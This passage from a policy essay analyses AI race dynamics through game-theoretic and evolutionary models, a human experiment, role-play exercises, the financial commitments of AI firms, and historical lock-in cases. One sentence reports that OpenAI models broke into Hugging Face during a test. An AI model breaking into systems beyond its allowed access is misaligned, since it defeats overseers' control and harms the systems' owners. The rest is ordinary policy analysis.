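| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.05, both firms would rather race, even though racing brings a 39% chance of disaster within ten years and makes it certain eventually. They count only the profits they would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

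The two cut-offs reflect the cost of slowing down. When both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up 1 − g of capability a year but benefits from its rival's slower progress. The net cost is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.10 a year in lost profit growth, so joint restraint is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard at least that large. A firm that slows alone gets no such benefit and loses (1 − g)α, or 0.25 a year.

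Between 0.10 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At 0.15, both firms would earn more by pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. If the two are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival keeps pushing the frontier forward. A firm that is slightly ahead could stay at the threshold and have a safe period while its rival caught up. But its profits would shrink by about 5% a year, and even if the safe period lasted forever, it would be worth only 2.86, against 4 for racing. Above 0.25, the leader does better by staying at the threshold, even if its rival never slows down.

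The width of this middle region is (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. As in the assurance game, the firms need confidence in each other rather than a penalty, so a convincing announcement might be enough to move them from racing to pacing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) presents another model with a similar implication. If one company can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

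Fudenberg and Koh also show that when the hazard is no higher than the upper cut-off, a grim trigger (the threat to race forever) can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as a permanent race. The threat can't sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.05, because both firms prefer a permanent race.

### Limits of that restraint

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms have to start it in time. At a hazard of 0.15, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms will not pause if they are more than about 0.5 above the threshold, because safety work would need over a year to catch up. During that year, their profits would not grow and the danger would remain. If both firms race from the threshold, they get that far above it in only about a year.

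The pacing profile also requires a leader to wait while its rival catches up, which no leading company or government has shown much interest in doing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain that lets the leader keep its position. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. The bargain is self-enforcing under some conditions, but when being ahead is very valuable, it works only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large.

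Cooperation between firms isn't necessarily safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in part of the middle region, which includes the example with a hazard of 0.15, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each lets the other push ahead in exchange for a later turn of its own. Two companies that trusted each other completely might prefer that arrangement to a safe one.

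When safety progresses faster, a firm gives up less by staying on the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cut-offs in the example fall to 0.02 and 0.05.

### What a rival cannot see

The threat of renewed racing deters cheating only if each firm notices quickly enough when the other speeds up. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between reaching a capability and deploying it. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but the lead remains, and the firm that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

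In the example with a hazard of 0.15, racing in secret is worth 4.6 if the lag is one year, which is less than the 5 from pacing. Racing becomes the better choice when the lag exceeds about 1.8 years. Secrecy does the most harm when the hazard is low and the case for restraint is already weak. The longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing is only four months if the hazard is 0.11, but more than four and a half years if it is 0.20. At 0.25 or above, they can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

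Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by embedding evaluators from METR, which assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities. They may understate the case for such commitments, because undeployed systems are harmless in their model. But OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and companies use unreleased models to speed up their own research.

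Openness does not always help in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Each firm in that model runs at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but competition makes them stop late. In one example, the two firms would stop after 1.0 years if they split the market equally whoever was ahead. When a lead brings a larger share, the last firm stops after between 1.9 and 3.5 years. The hazard rate is 0.3 a year at the earlier date and 0.8 at the later one.

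If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be equilibria, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that news before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection removes the problem because the first firm to stop risks little.

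An agreement to slow down reversibly should be easier to start than one to halt permanently, because a firm that can resume work has less to fear from going first.

### The assumptions that matter most

The September model has only two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh argue that their limit on how far the race goes extends to any number of firms, as long as everyone sees every stop immediately. Each firm can stop knowing that the others will see it and stop in turn, down to the last, which would rather stop than continue alone. But this reasoning works only if every firm trusts all the others to act sensibly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence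 has a negative expected value for them.

Safety also improves at a fixed rate in the September model, whatever the firms do. A real company that slows down could move researchers and computing power to safety work, as the companies in Gan's model can, and this would make restraint more rewarding. But if researchers need more capable models to learn how to control them, as Amodei argued about the models of 2023, slower development might also slow safety work.

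The model leaves out the cost of development, so a pause saves no money. In reality, training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and a firm that postponed the next one would keep that money for a while. By itself, this omission makes restraint look harder than it is.

The model also omits the possibility that one firm wins outright, which is more troubling. Profits in the model rise smoothly with capability, so rivals always have time to punish a firm that cheats. If a firm could gain a decisive advantage by reaching some level of AI first, its rivals might have no chance to retaliate.

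### Races with a finish line

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race between pairs of developers, run over a number of rounds, with a large prize at the finish line. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players in a large population tend to copy whoever is earning more, so successful strategies spread. In each round, a developer either takes precautions or skips them, and skipping them makes it s times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

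Suppose the race is short and the prize is far larger than anything earned along the way. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each loses its share with probability p. If p is greater than 1 − 1/s, both would be better off if both developed safely. But a safe developer wins nothing against an unsafe one, which takes the whole prize. A developer equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival therefore does better by developing safely only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

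If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and leaves the players better off on average. Above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. Between the two, players would do better if everyone developed safely, but unsafe development spreads.

Han and colleagues also included players who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, a milder version of the grim trigger. In a short race, this did not change the thresholds. A rival that skips precautions in the first round gets ahead, and copying it afterward does not win back the lost ground. Copying had more effect in long races, where the prize was so distant that profits along the way mattered more. There, players who copied their rivals could hold off unsafe developers over a wider range of risks than players who were always safe,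 provided outsiders rarely caught unsafe development. So whether rivals can hold back without an enforcer depends partly on whether frontier AI is more like a lasting market or a short race to a single prize, and people in the industry disagree about that.

In this basic model, every developer can compete with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed the players in networks where most had few competitors and a small number had many. Unsafe development became less common under almost all the conditions they tried. A regular grid, where every player had the same number of neighbours, made hardly any difference. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected firms. This may be useful for regulating the many companies that build products with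 AI, but the handful of frontier developers all compete directly with one another, which is closer to the basic model.

### An experiment with real players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of Han's model on people. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who were paired up. Each played a company in a technology race that lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

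In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

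Those three levels fall in the three zones that Han and colleagues had identified, so under their model play should be much safer at 90% than at 60%. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, and it failed. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, a small to moderate difference (about a third of a standard deviation). The players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

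The 90% risk of a setback did so little partly because it applied to constant cheating, while a small amount of cheating could win the whole prize. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step and, even in the 90% group, carries only a 10% chance of a setback. It brings an expected 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

The comparison with the 10% group is weaker than it looks. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups from the second round onwards were no longer statistically significant.

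When their main predictions were not supported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high. But in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the 1.9 drops to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

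The finding about falling behind is less robust. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates did not show that being behind made them more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that did not separate cases by players' previous choices, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The idea that those who fall behind take more risks is plausible and agrees with the models of uneven races, but this experiment gives it only modest support.

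Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted a new evolutionary model to the results, adding players who open with an Unsafe move and then copy their rival. The model reproduced the general pattern, but it fitted best when players had only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often tried strategies at random. It therefore describes the participants reasonably well but is a poor guide to how a calculating firm would behave.

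A laboratory game like this can show that a race tempts ordinary people to cut corners even when they have no ill will towards their rival and don't especially like risk. It can also show that a prediction was wrong, as it did here. It can't show how often a company or a government would cut corners. The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes. They couldn't negotiate, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Companies and governments can talk, sign agreements and fear a common catastrophe, all of which should make restraint easier. But they also have far more to gain from winning and can hide their moves, whereas the participants saw every choice their rival had made.

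### Role-play exercises

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI. They can negotiate, spy on one another, impose policies and keep their research secret.

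The facilitators found that players usually cooperated only when a government imposed it, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

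This fits the theory that secrecy undermines restraint, but it isn't independent evidence for it. The three facilitators who drew these lessons had also designed the game and decided on the spot what happened when players tried something the rules did not cover. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions and do not report how often agreements held. Most sessions included some people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, which makes the players' reasoning more realistic than that of an online sample. But many players came from circles already worried about AI, and they knew the game was meant to raise awareness of AI's catastrophic risks.

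## Does money already spent make a limit harder to accept?

Economics textbooks advise people to ignore sunk costs, which are money they have spent and cannot get back. Suppose a company has spent $900 million developing a product and needs another $200 million to finish it. If the finished product will bring in only $150 million, the company should stop, because finishing would lose it another $50 million and the $900 million is gone either way. By this rule, the large sums that companies have already spent on AI give them no reason to oppose a limit on its development.

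But a limit can reduce what an existing data centre will earn from now on, and under the textbook rule, an owner who defends future income is acting rationally. Psychologists use the term "sunk cost effect" for the tendency to carry on with a project because one has already paid for it, even when stopping would be better. Compensation or a long notice period might win over an owner who is defending future income, but would do little to persuade a manager who can't bear to admit a mistake.

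### A data centre before and after a limit

Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion, roughly what Google spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The owner expects it to earn $16 billion a year after running costs, or $80 billion over five years, and then to be worthless. Now suppose a limit on AI halves this income.

If the owner knows about the limit in advance, it doesn't build, because $40 billion of income would not cover a cost of $50 billion. If the limit arrives just after the centre opens, the owner keeps the machines running because they still bring in $8 billion a year. But it earns $40 billion less than it expected, so it has a $40 billion stake in preventing the limit. The centre has become a stranded asset, meaning one that loses value early because rules or markets have changed. The term is common in climate policy, usually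 for coal-fired power stations.

Sunk spending accounts for only part of that stake. The limit would have cost the owner $30 billion in profit even before construction, so building the centre raised the stake by $10 billion. The increase is much larger for a project with a small expected profit. If the owner had expected only $11 billion a year, the limit would have cost it $5 billion before construction and $27.5 billion afterwards. Past spending therefore creates the most new opposition where companies expected little profit from what they built.

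Debt makes the owner more vulnerable to a limit. Suppose the owner borrowed $40 billion of the centre's cost at 6% interest and must repay about $9.5 billion a year. An annual income of $16 billion easily covers the payments, but if the limit cuts that to $8 billion, the owner defaults and goes bankrupt. The lenders take over the centre and keep all its machines running. Of the $40 billion loss, the owner bears $32.5 billion and the lenders $7.5 billion.

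Delay is expensive too, because chips lose value quickly. Google told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending that quarter went on servers and network equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. At that share, the $50 billion data centre would contain $32.5 billion of equipment, which would lose about $5.4 billion of its value every year even if a halt left it unused.

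### Why managers persist with projects they chose

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested whether people put more money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves. He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of a company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while the others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All of them then saw several years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it an average of $13.1 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division averages of between $8.4 million and $9.2 million.

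Staw had varied who was responsible for the earlier decision, and in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer varied whether money had already been spent. In one of their questions, people imagined running a company that could spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane invisible to radar, although a competitor already had a better one. Of the 48 people told that the company had already put $9 million into the project, 41 chose to spend the money, compared with 10 of the 60 told that the project had not started.

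Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real purchases, in which they gave discounts to a randomly chosen subset of 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to about 4.1 of the five plays, and those with discounts went to about 3.3. In the second half the groups no longer differed significantly, so the effect of having paid more seems to have worn off within months.

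Later tests have given mixed results. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples to imagine having a ticket for a football match on a freezing day. People who imagined having paid for the ticket were keener to go than those who imagined getting it free, by a modest 0.3 standard deviations or so. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007) looked for the effect in a computer game played for real money and found it small and inconsistent.

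The evidence closest to corporate decision-making comes from banks. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. This fits the idea that people protect their own decisions, although new managers also have a selfish reason to blame bad loans on their predecessors.

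Many of the people who ordered today's data centres still run the companies that would have to accept a limit, and they may be reluctant to admit that the spending was a mistake. But nobody has shown that this reluctance is driving AI investment, and executives who expected enormous returns would behave in the same way. Amazon's managers told investors in October that they saw "a once in a lifetime opportunity". A limit imposed from outside might even weaken the reluctance, since a manager who stops because the law requires it doesn't have to admit to a bad decision.

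### What companies had spent and promised by late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

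These companies used to pay for most of their growth out of profits but now borrow heavily. TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) cited a Nikkei Asia estimate that the four and Oracle together had about $3 trillion of debt, more than half of it outside their balance sheets.

They have also promised to buy much more. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes how a company can sign a contract for servers, power or buildings and keep it off its balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Bloomberg found that such contracts, together with leases that had not yet begun, came to more than $3 trillion at the same five companies, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The $3 trillion total includes some items unrelated to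 data centres, such as content licences, and probably overlaps with Nikkei's figure. Some of the payments stretch over decades.

A company that can't cancel a promise to spend money is in much the same position as if it had already spent it. The companies that build frontier models have made some of the largest promises. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion, using the maximum where a contract allows for a range. OpenAI plans to spend more than it has signed for. In July it told investors that it would need $856 billion for computing, up from about $600 billion in February, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

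Anthropic must pay about $442 billion of its total whether or not it uses the computers, unless a supplier seriously breaks the contract. Other deals are easier to cancel. For instance, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that either Anthropic or SpaceX could cancel an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

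Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments. Even a limit that only slowed this growth could leave it short of money.

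Yet Anthropic has spent surprisingly little so far. By late October it had raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic is constrained by money it has promised to spend, rather than money it has already spent. OpenAI has used up more of its money, spending $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

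Stock market listings have brought in many more owners. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO in November 2026, passing SpaceX's June record of $75 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

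Before Anthropic's listing, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported that the company was expected to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, more than twelve times all the money it had raised by then. Most of that value depends on expected growth, so a limit could wipe out much of it even if every data centre kept running and every customer stayed. The founders and early employees would lose paper wealth that nobody had spent on AI, but people who bought shares at the listing would lose their own money.

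### Who would bear the loss

OpenAI had no debt in June 2026 and spent only $46 million on capital projects in a quarter, according to Dina's *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (2026). Other companies own most of the data centres it uses. Oracle alone has contracts with it worth about $300 billion, and ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reported in November that Oracle had secured all the financing it needed to expand OpenAI's infrastructure, partly from its own suppliers. If a limit left OpenAI unable to pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders.

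Anthropic would first have to pay out of its own reserves, at its shareholders' expense. Including the proceeds of the listing, those reserves are roughly $210 billion, or about half of its non-cancellable commitments. If the reserves ran out, suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be left with computers meant for Anthropic. The suppliers could rent the computers to other customers, but at a lower price if the limit had reduced demand everywhere.

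Some contracts move risk in ways that are hard to see from a company's accounts. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026) explained that Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs mostly to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The venture that owns the site sold about $27 billion of bonds to build it. Meta has agreed to rent it for four years from 2029 and can extend the lease to twenty years. If Meta leaves early, it must make up the bondholders' losses. Meta's shareholders therefore carry much of the risk, even though the building does not appear among Meta's assets.

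The public also has money at stake. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its listing for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Its employees could sell only 10% of their holdings on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so most of their wealth still depended on the company's future. A politician who voted for a strict limit would be reducing voters' savings, and industry lobbyists are likely to point this out.

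However, ordinary shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and an independent trust can choose most of the board. The law also requires the company to weigh its public mission against its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay less than two weeks after the listing, when it had hundreds of billions of dollars in outstanding commitments, so these do not rule out all restraint.

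### Why a limit might cost the owners less than they fear

A cap on training new models would not stop companies from selling the ones they have. It might even raise their profits for a while. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers. If every developer faced the same cap, Anthropic also would not lose customers to a rival's much better model.

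Many of Anthropic's contracts are non-cancellable, though, so it could not simply stop paying for computers it no longer needed for research and would have to find another use for them. Most chips that train models can also run them for customers, but based on spending figures for early 2026, using all of Anthropic's computers this way would have required about five times as much customer use. Such an increase is conceivable, since Anthropic's revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year. But some of that growth came from better models, and a cap would limit further improvements.

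Efficiency gains could make the gap harder to fill. Meta expects the cost of running its Muse model to fall by more than 90% within a year. If that saving came entirely from using fewer chips, it would take more than ten times as much work to keep the same chips busy. Lower prices would attract more use, though nobody knows how much more. A cap on only the largest training runs would also still allow smaller experiments and safety research, which need chips.

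Some owners could profit from a limit. If governments banned new data centres, existing ones would become scarcer. If the $50 billion centre's income rose by a quarter as a result, its owner would gain $20 billion over five years and might well support the ban. Karpf similarly argues that Anthropic's proposals all work to its own advantage. For example, they would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay the listing.

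Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted another coincidence, that Anthropic reportedly filed for its listing only days before publishing a June report that raised the idea of a slowdown. The timing proves little, since a company about to sell shares also has good reason not to suggest that its growth might stop. Financial self-interest also does not easily explain why Anthropic later delayed its own training while its competitors were free to continue.

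A freeze suits a company that is ahead and already has paying customers, but it could hurt one that is behind. Meta, whose commitments exceed $800 billion, told investors that Muse would become profitable once its revenue was "at scale". A freeze before then could leave Meta with enormous bills and a second-rate product. Past investment may make a leader more willing to accept a limit and a laggard less willing, which adds to the difficulty that Roussel and colleagues found in uneven races.

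### Which limits would strand the investment

How much a limit threatens depends mainly on whether existing machines can go on earning under it.

| Limit | Likely effect on existing data centres | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|
| A short wait before a new model may help to build the next | Almost none | Shareholders, if growth slows |
| A cap on the size of training runs | Income falls unless customers take up the spare capacity | Developers with large fixed contracts |
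| A ceiling on the capability of models | Income from permitted models continues | Shareholders, and developers still catching up |
| A ban on new data centres | Income may rise | Chip makers, builders and owners of half-finished sites |
| A shutdown of existing data centres or models | Income stops | Owners, lenders and suppliers |

Pacing is therefore much easier to reconcile with past investment than a shutdown is. Financially, it would mainly damage the expectation of very fast growth, on which share prices and many of the newest contracts depend. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A limit on self-improvement would directly disrupt that plan, but if the limit also bound the rivals, Anthropic would have much less reason to fear losing to them.

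Announcing a limit in advance would reduce the losses. If the limit in the data-centre example took effect three years after the centre opened, the owner would lose $16 billion instead of $40 billion. Servers wear out in about six years, so a limit announced six years ahead would affect few of the chips now in use, although buildings and some leases last much longer. But if the danger is as close as Amodei fears, a limit that took effect years later would not help.

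Governments that can't wait could pay compensation. When Germany decided to phase out coal, it agreed to pay two lignite companies up to €4.35 billion for closing their plants early. States have also accepted such losses themselves, scrapping warships under the 1922 naval treaty. Covering the losses from an AI shutdown would be far more expensive, and the cost is rising. Fitzgerald expects Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to spend about $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". If governments announced a limit that investors believed in, companies would leave some data centres unbuilt, and fewer owners would have a reason to fight the limit.

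## Can a technology become too widely used to limit?

Compensation might win over the owners of data centres, but people who use AI could also lose out under a limit. If enough of them come to rely on it, a government may be too late to impose one. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this problem the dilemma of control in 1980. A technology is easy to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

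The record since then is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators often started late but then caught up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean up their exhaust. Catching up counts as success only if the damage builds up slowly enough for someone to repair it. Regulators have also had more trouble with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and hard to define, a description that fits AI.

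### How a small lead can decide the outcome

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) explains how early choices can bind later users. In a simple version of its model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose technology A or B and keep it. Half value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter adds 1 to the value of the technology they chose, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

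Suppose the first three people all happen to prefer A. The fourth prefers B, which is still worth 10 to that person, but A is now worth 8 + 3 = 11. The fourth person chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the fifth. Once either option leads by more than 2, everyone who follows chooses it.

At the start, each technology has an even chance of winning, and one locks in after nine users on average. If the first user prefers A, A's chance rises to two thirds. The winner may be the worse technology. Suppose each adopter of B added 2 to B's value instead of 1. If 99 people have already chosen A, the hundredth gets at most 109 from A, but would have got more than 200 from B if the others had chosen B.

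A small subsidy can't reverse the outcome. If A is 100 users ahead, paying each new user 90 to choose B changes nobody's choice. With a payment above 102, everyone chooses B, and after 103 more users B leads by 3 and the subsidy can end. Lock-in also requires that the benefits of wide use keep growing. If earlier adopters could never add more than 1 in total to a technology's value, no lead would outweigh a preference worth 2, and both technologies would keep attracting users.

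A law can also make everyone switch at once. Arthur opens with the choice of which side of the road to drive on, where no driver can sensibly switch alone. Sweden moved its traffic from left to right in a single night in 1967, after four years of preparation. Similarly, a company that alone gives up an AI system may lose customers to its rivals, but it loses fewer if the rivals have to give theirs up too. Wide use therefore makes voluntary restraint harder, but it is a weaker argument against a binding limit.

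### Keyboards, power grids and cars

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to a typewriter of the 1870s whose moving parts jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. At the beginning of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming. But touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s, was taught on QWERTY from the start. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. By the mid-1890s, makers could change a keyboard cheaply but typists could not easily retrain, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists.

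David argued that the industry had settled on the wrong standard, QWERTY. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to a rival layout, Dvorak, repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the experiments and the history and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at only about 2% to 6%. These findings weaken QWERTY as an example of market failure, but retraining is costly whichever layout is better.

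People may keep using AI because it is hard to stop or because it is useful. If it is hard to stop because nobody wants to give it up first, a common rule can help. But if AI is very useful, a rule that took it away would be a real loss for everyone, however well governments coordinated it.

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power, used the term "technological momentum" for the inertia that such a large system acquires once it is in wide use (*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, 2020). By then, engineers have built careers on it, factories make its specialised parts, and banks have lent money against its equipment. But momentum takes time to build. Hughes pointed out in American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2026) that small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years.

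In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) applied these ideas to fossil fuels. In 1885 the petrol engine seemed the least promising way to power a car, but cheap fuel and some lucky events gave it a lead over steam and electricity. Mass production then made petrol cars cheaper, and roads, service stations and government agencies grew up around them. Unruh calls such a combination of technologies and institutions a techno-institutional complex. He considers lock-in persistent but not permanent, and later argued that escaping it may require pressure from outside the system (Unruh, 2002). In *Carbon Lock-In*, Seto, Davis and colleagues add that fossil fuels are especially prone to lock-in because their infrastructure is expensive and long-lasting.

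### Leaded petrol and asbestos

Governments can limit a technology that is already widely used. They removed lead from petrol and banned asbestos after both had been in use for decades.

| Product and place | First major restriction | Later ban | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1973: rules to reduce lead | 1996: ban for road vehicles | 23 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1985: ban on the blue and brown types | 1999: ban on the white type | 14 years |
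| Asbestos, United States | 1989: broad ban, mostly overturned by a court in 1991 | 2024: ban on the last type in use, with up to 12 years' grace for some factories | 35 years |

Lead went on sale as a petrol additive in 1923, and workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. Yet leaded petrol for cars remained on sale until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling it. Asbestos was also known to be harmful early, as British factory inspectors had reported harm from its dust in 1898. In both cases, manufacturers disputed how far the danger extended and governments let them carry on, so the delay had little to do with the ignorance that Collingridge stressed.

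Substitutes helped a great deal, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so each new car added to the demand for unleaded petrol. The need for compatibility, which had kept QWERTY in use, now helped to phase out lead. Lawsuits and fear of asbestos did much to reduce its use, even though the ban was overturned. American consumption of asbestos fell by more than 95% between 1973 and 2000.

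Withdrawing leaded petrol and asbestos did not remove everything already in use. Owners of older cars could buy leaded petrol for years, and many British schools and hospitals still contain asbestos. Governments found it much easier to stop new installations than to remove old ones.

These cases show that lock-in can be overcome, but not that it usually is. Nobody had to give up driving to remove lead from fuel, whereas coal and oil remain in heavy use more than thirty years after governments signed the first climate treaty. The withdrawals in the table took 14 to 35 years, which is far too slow if Amodei is right about the danger.

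### How far people depend on AI

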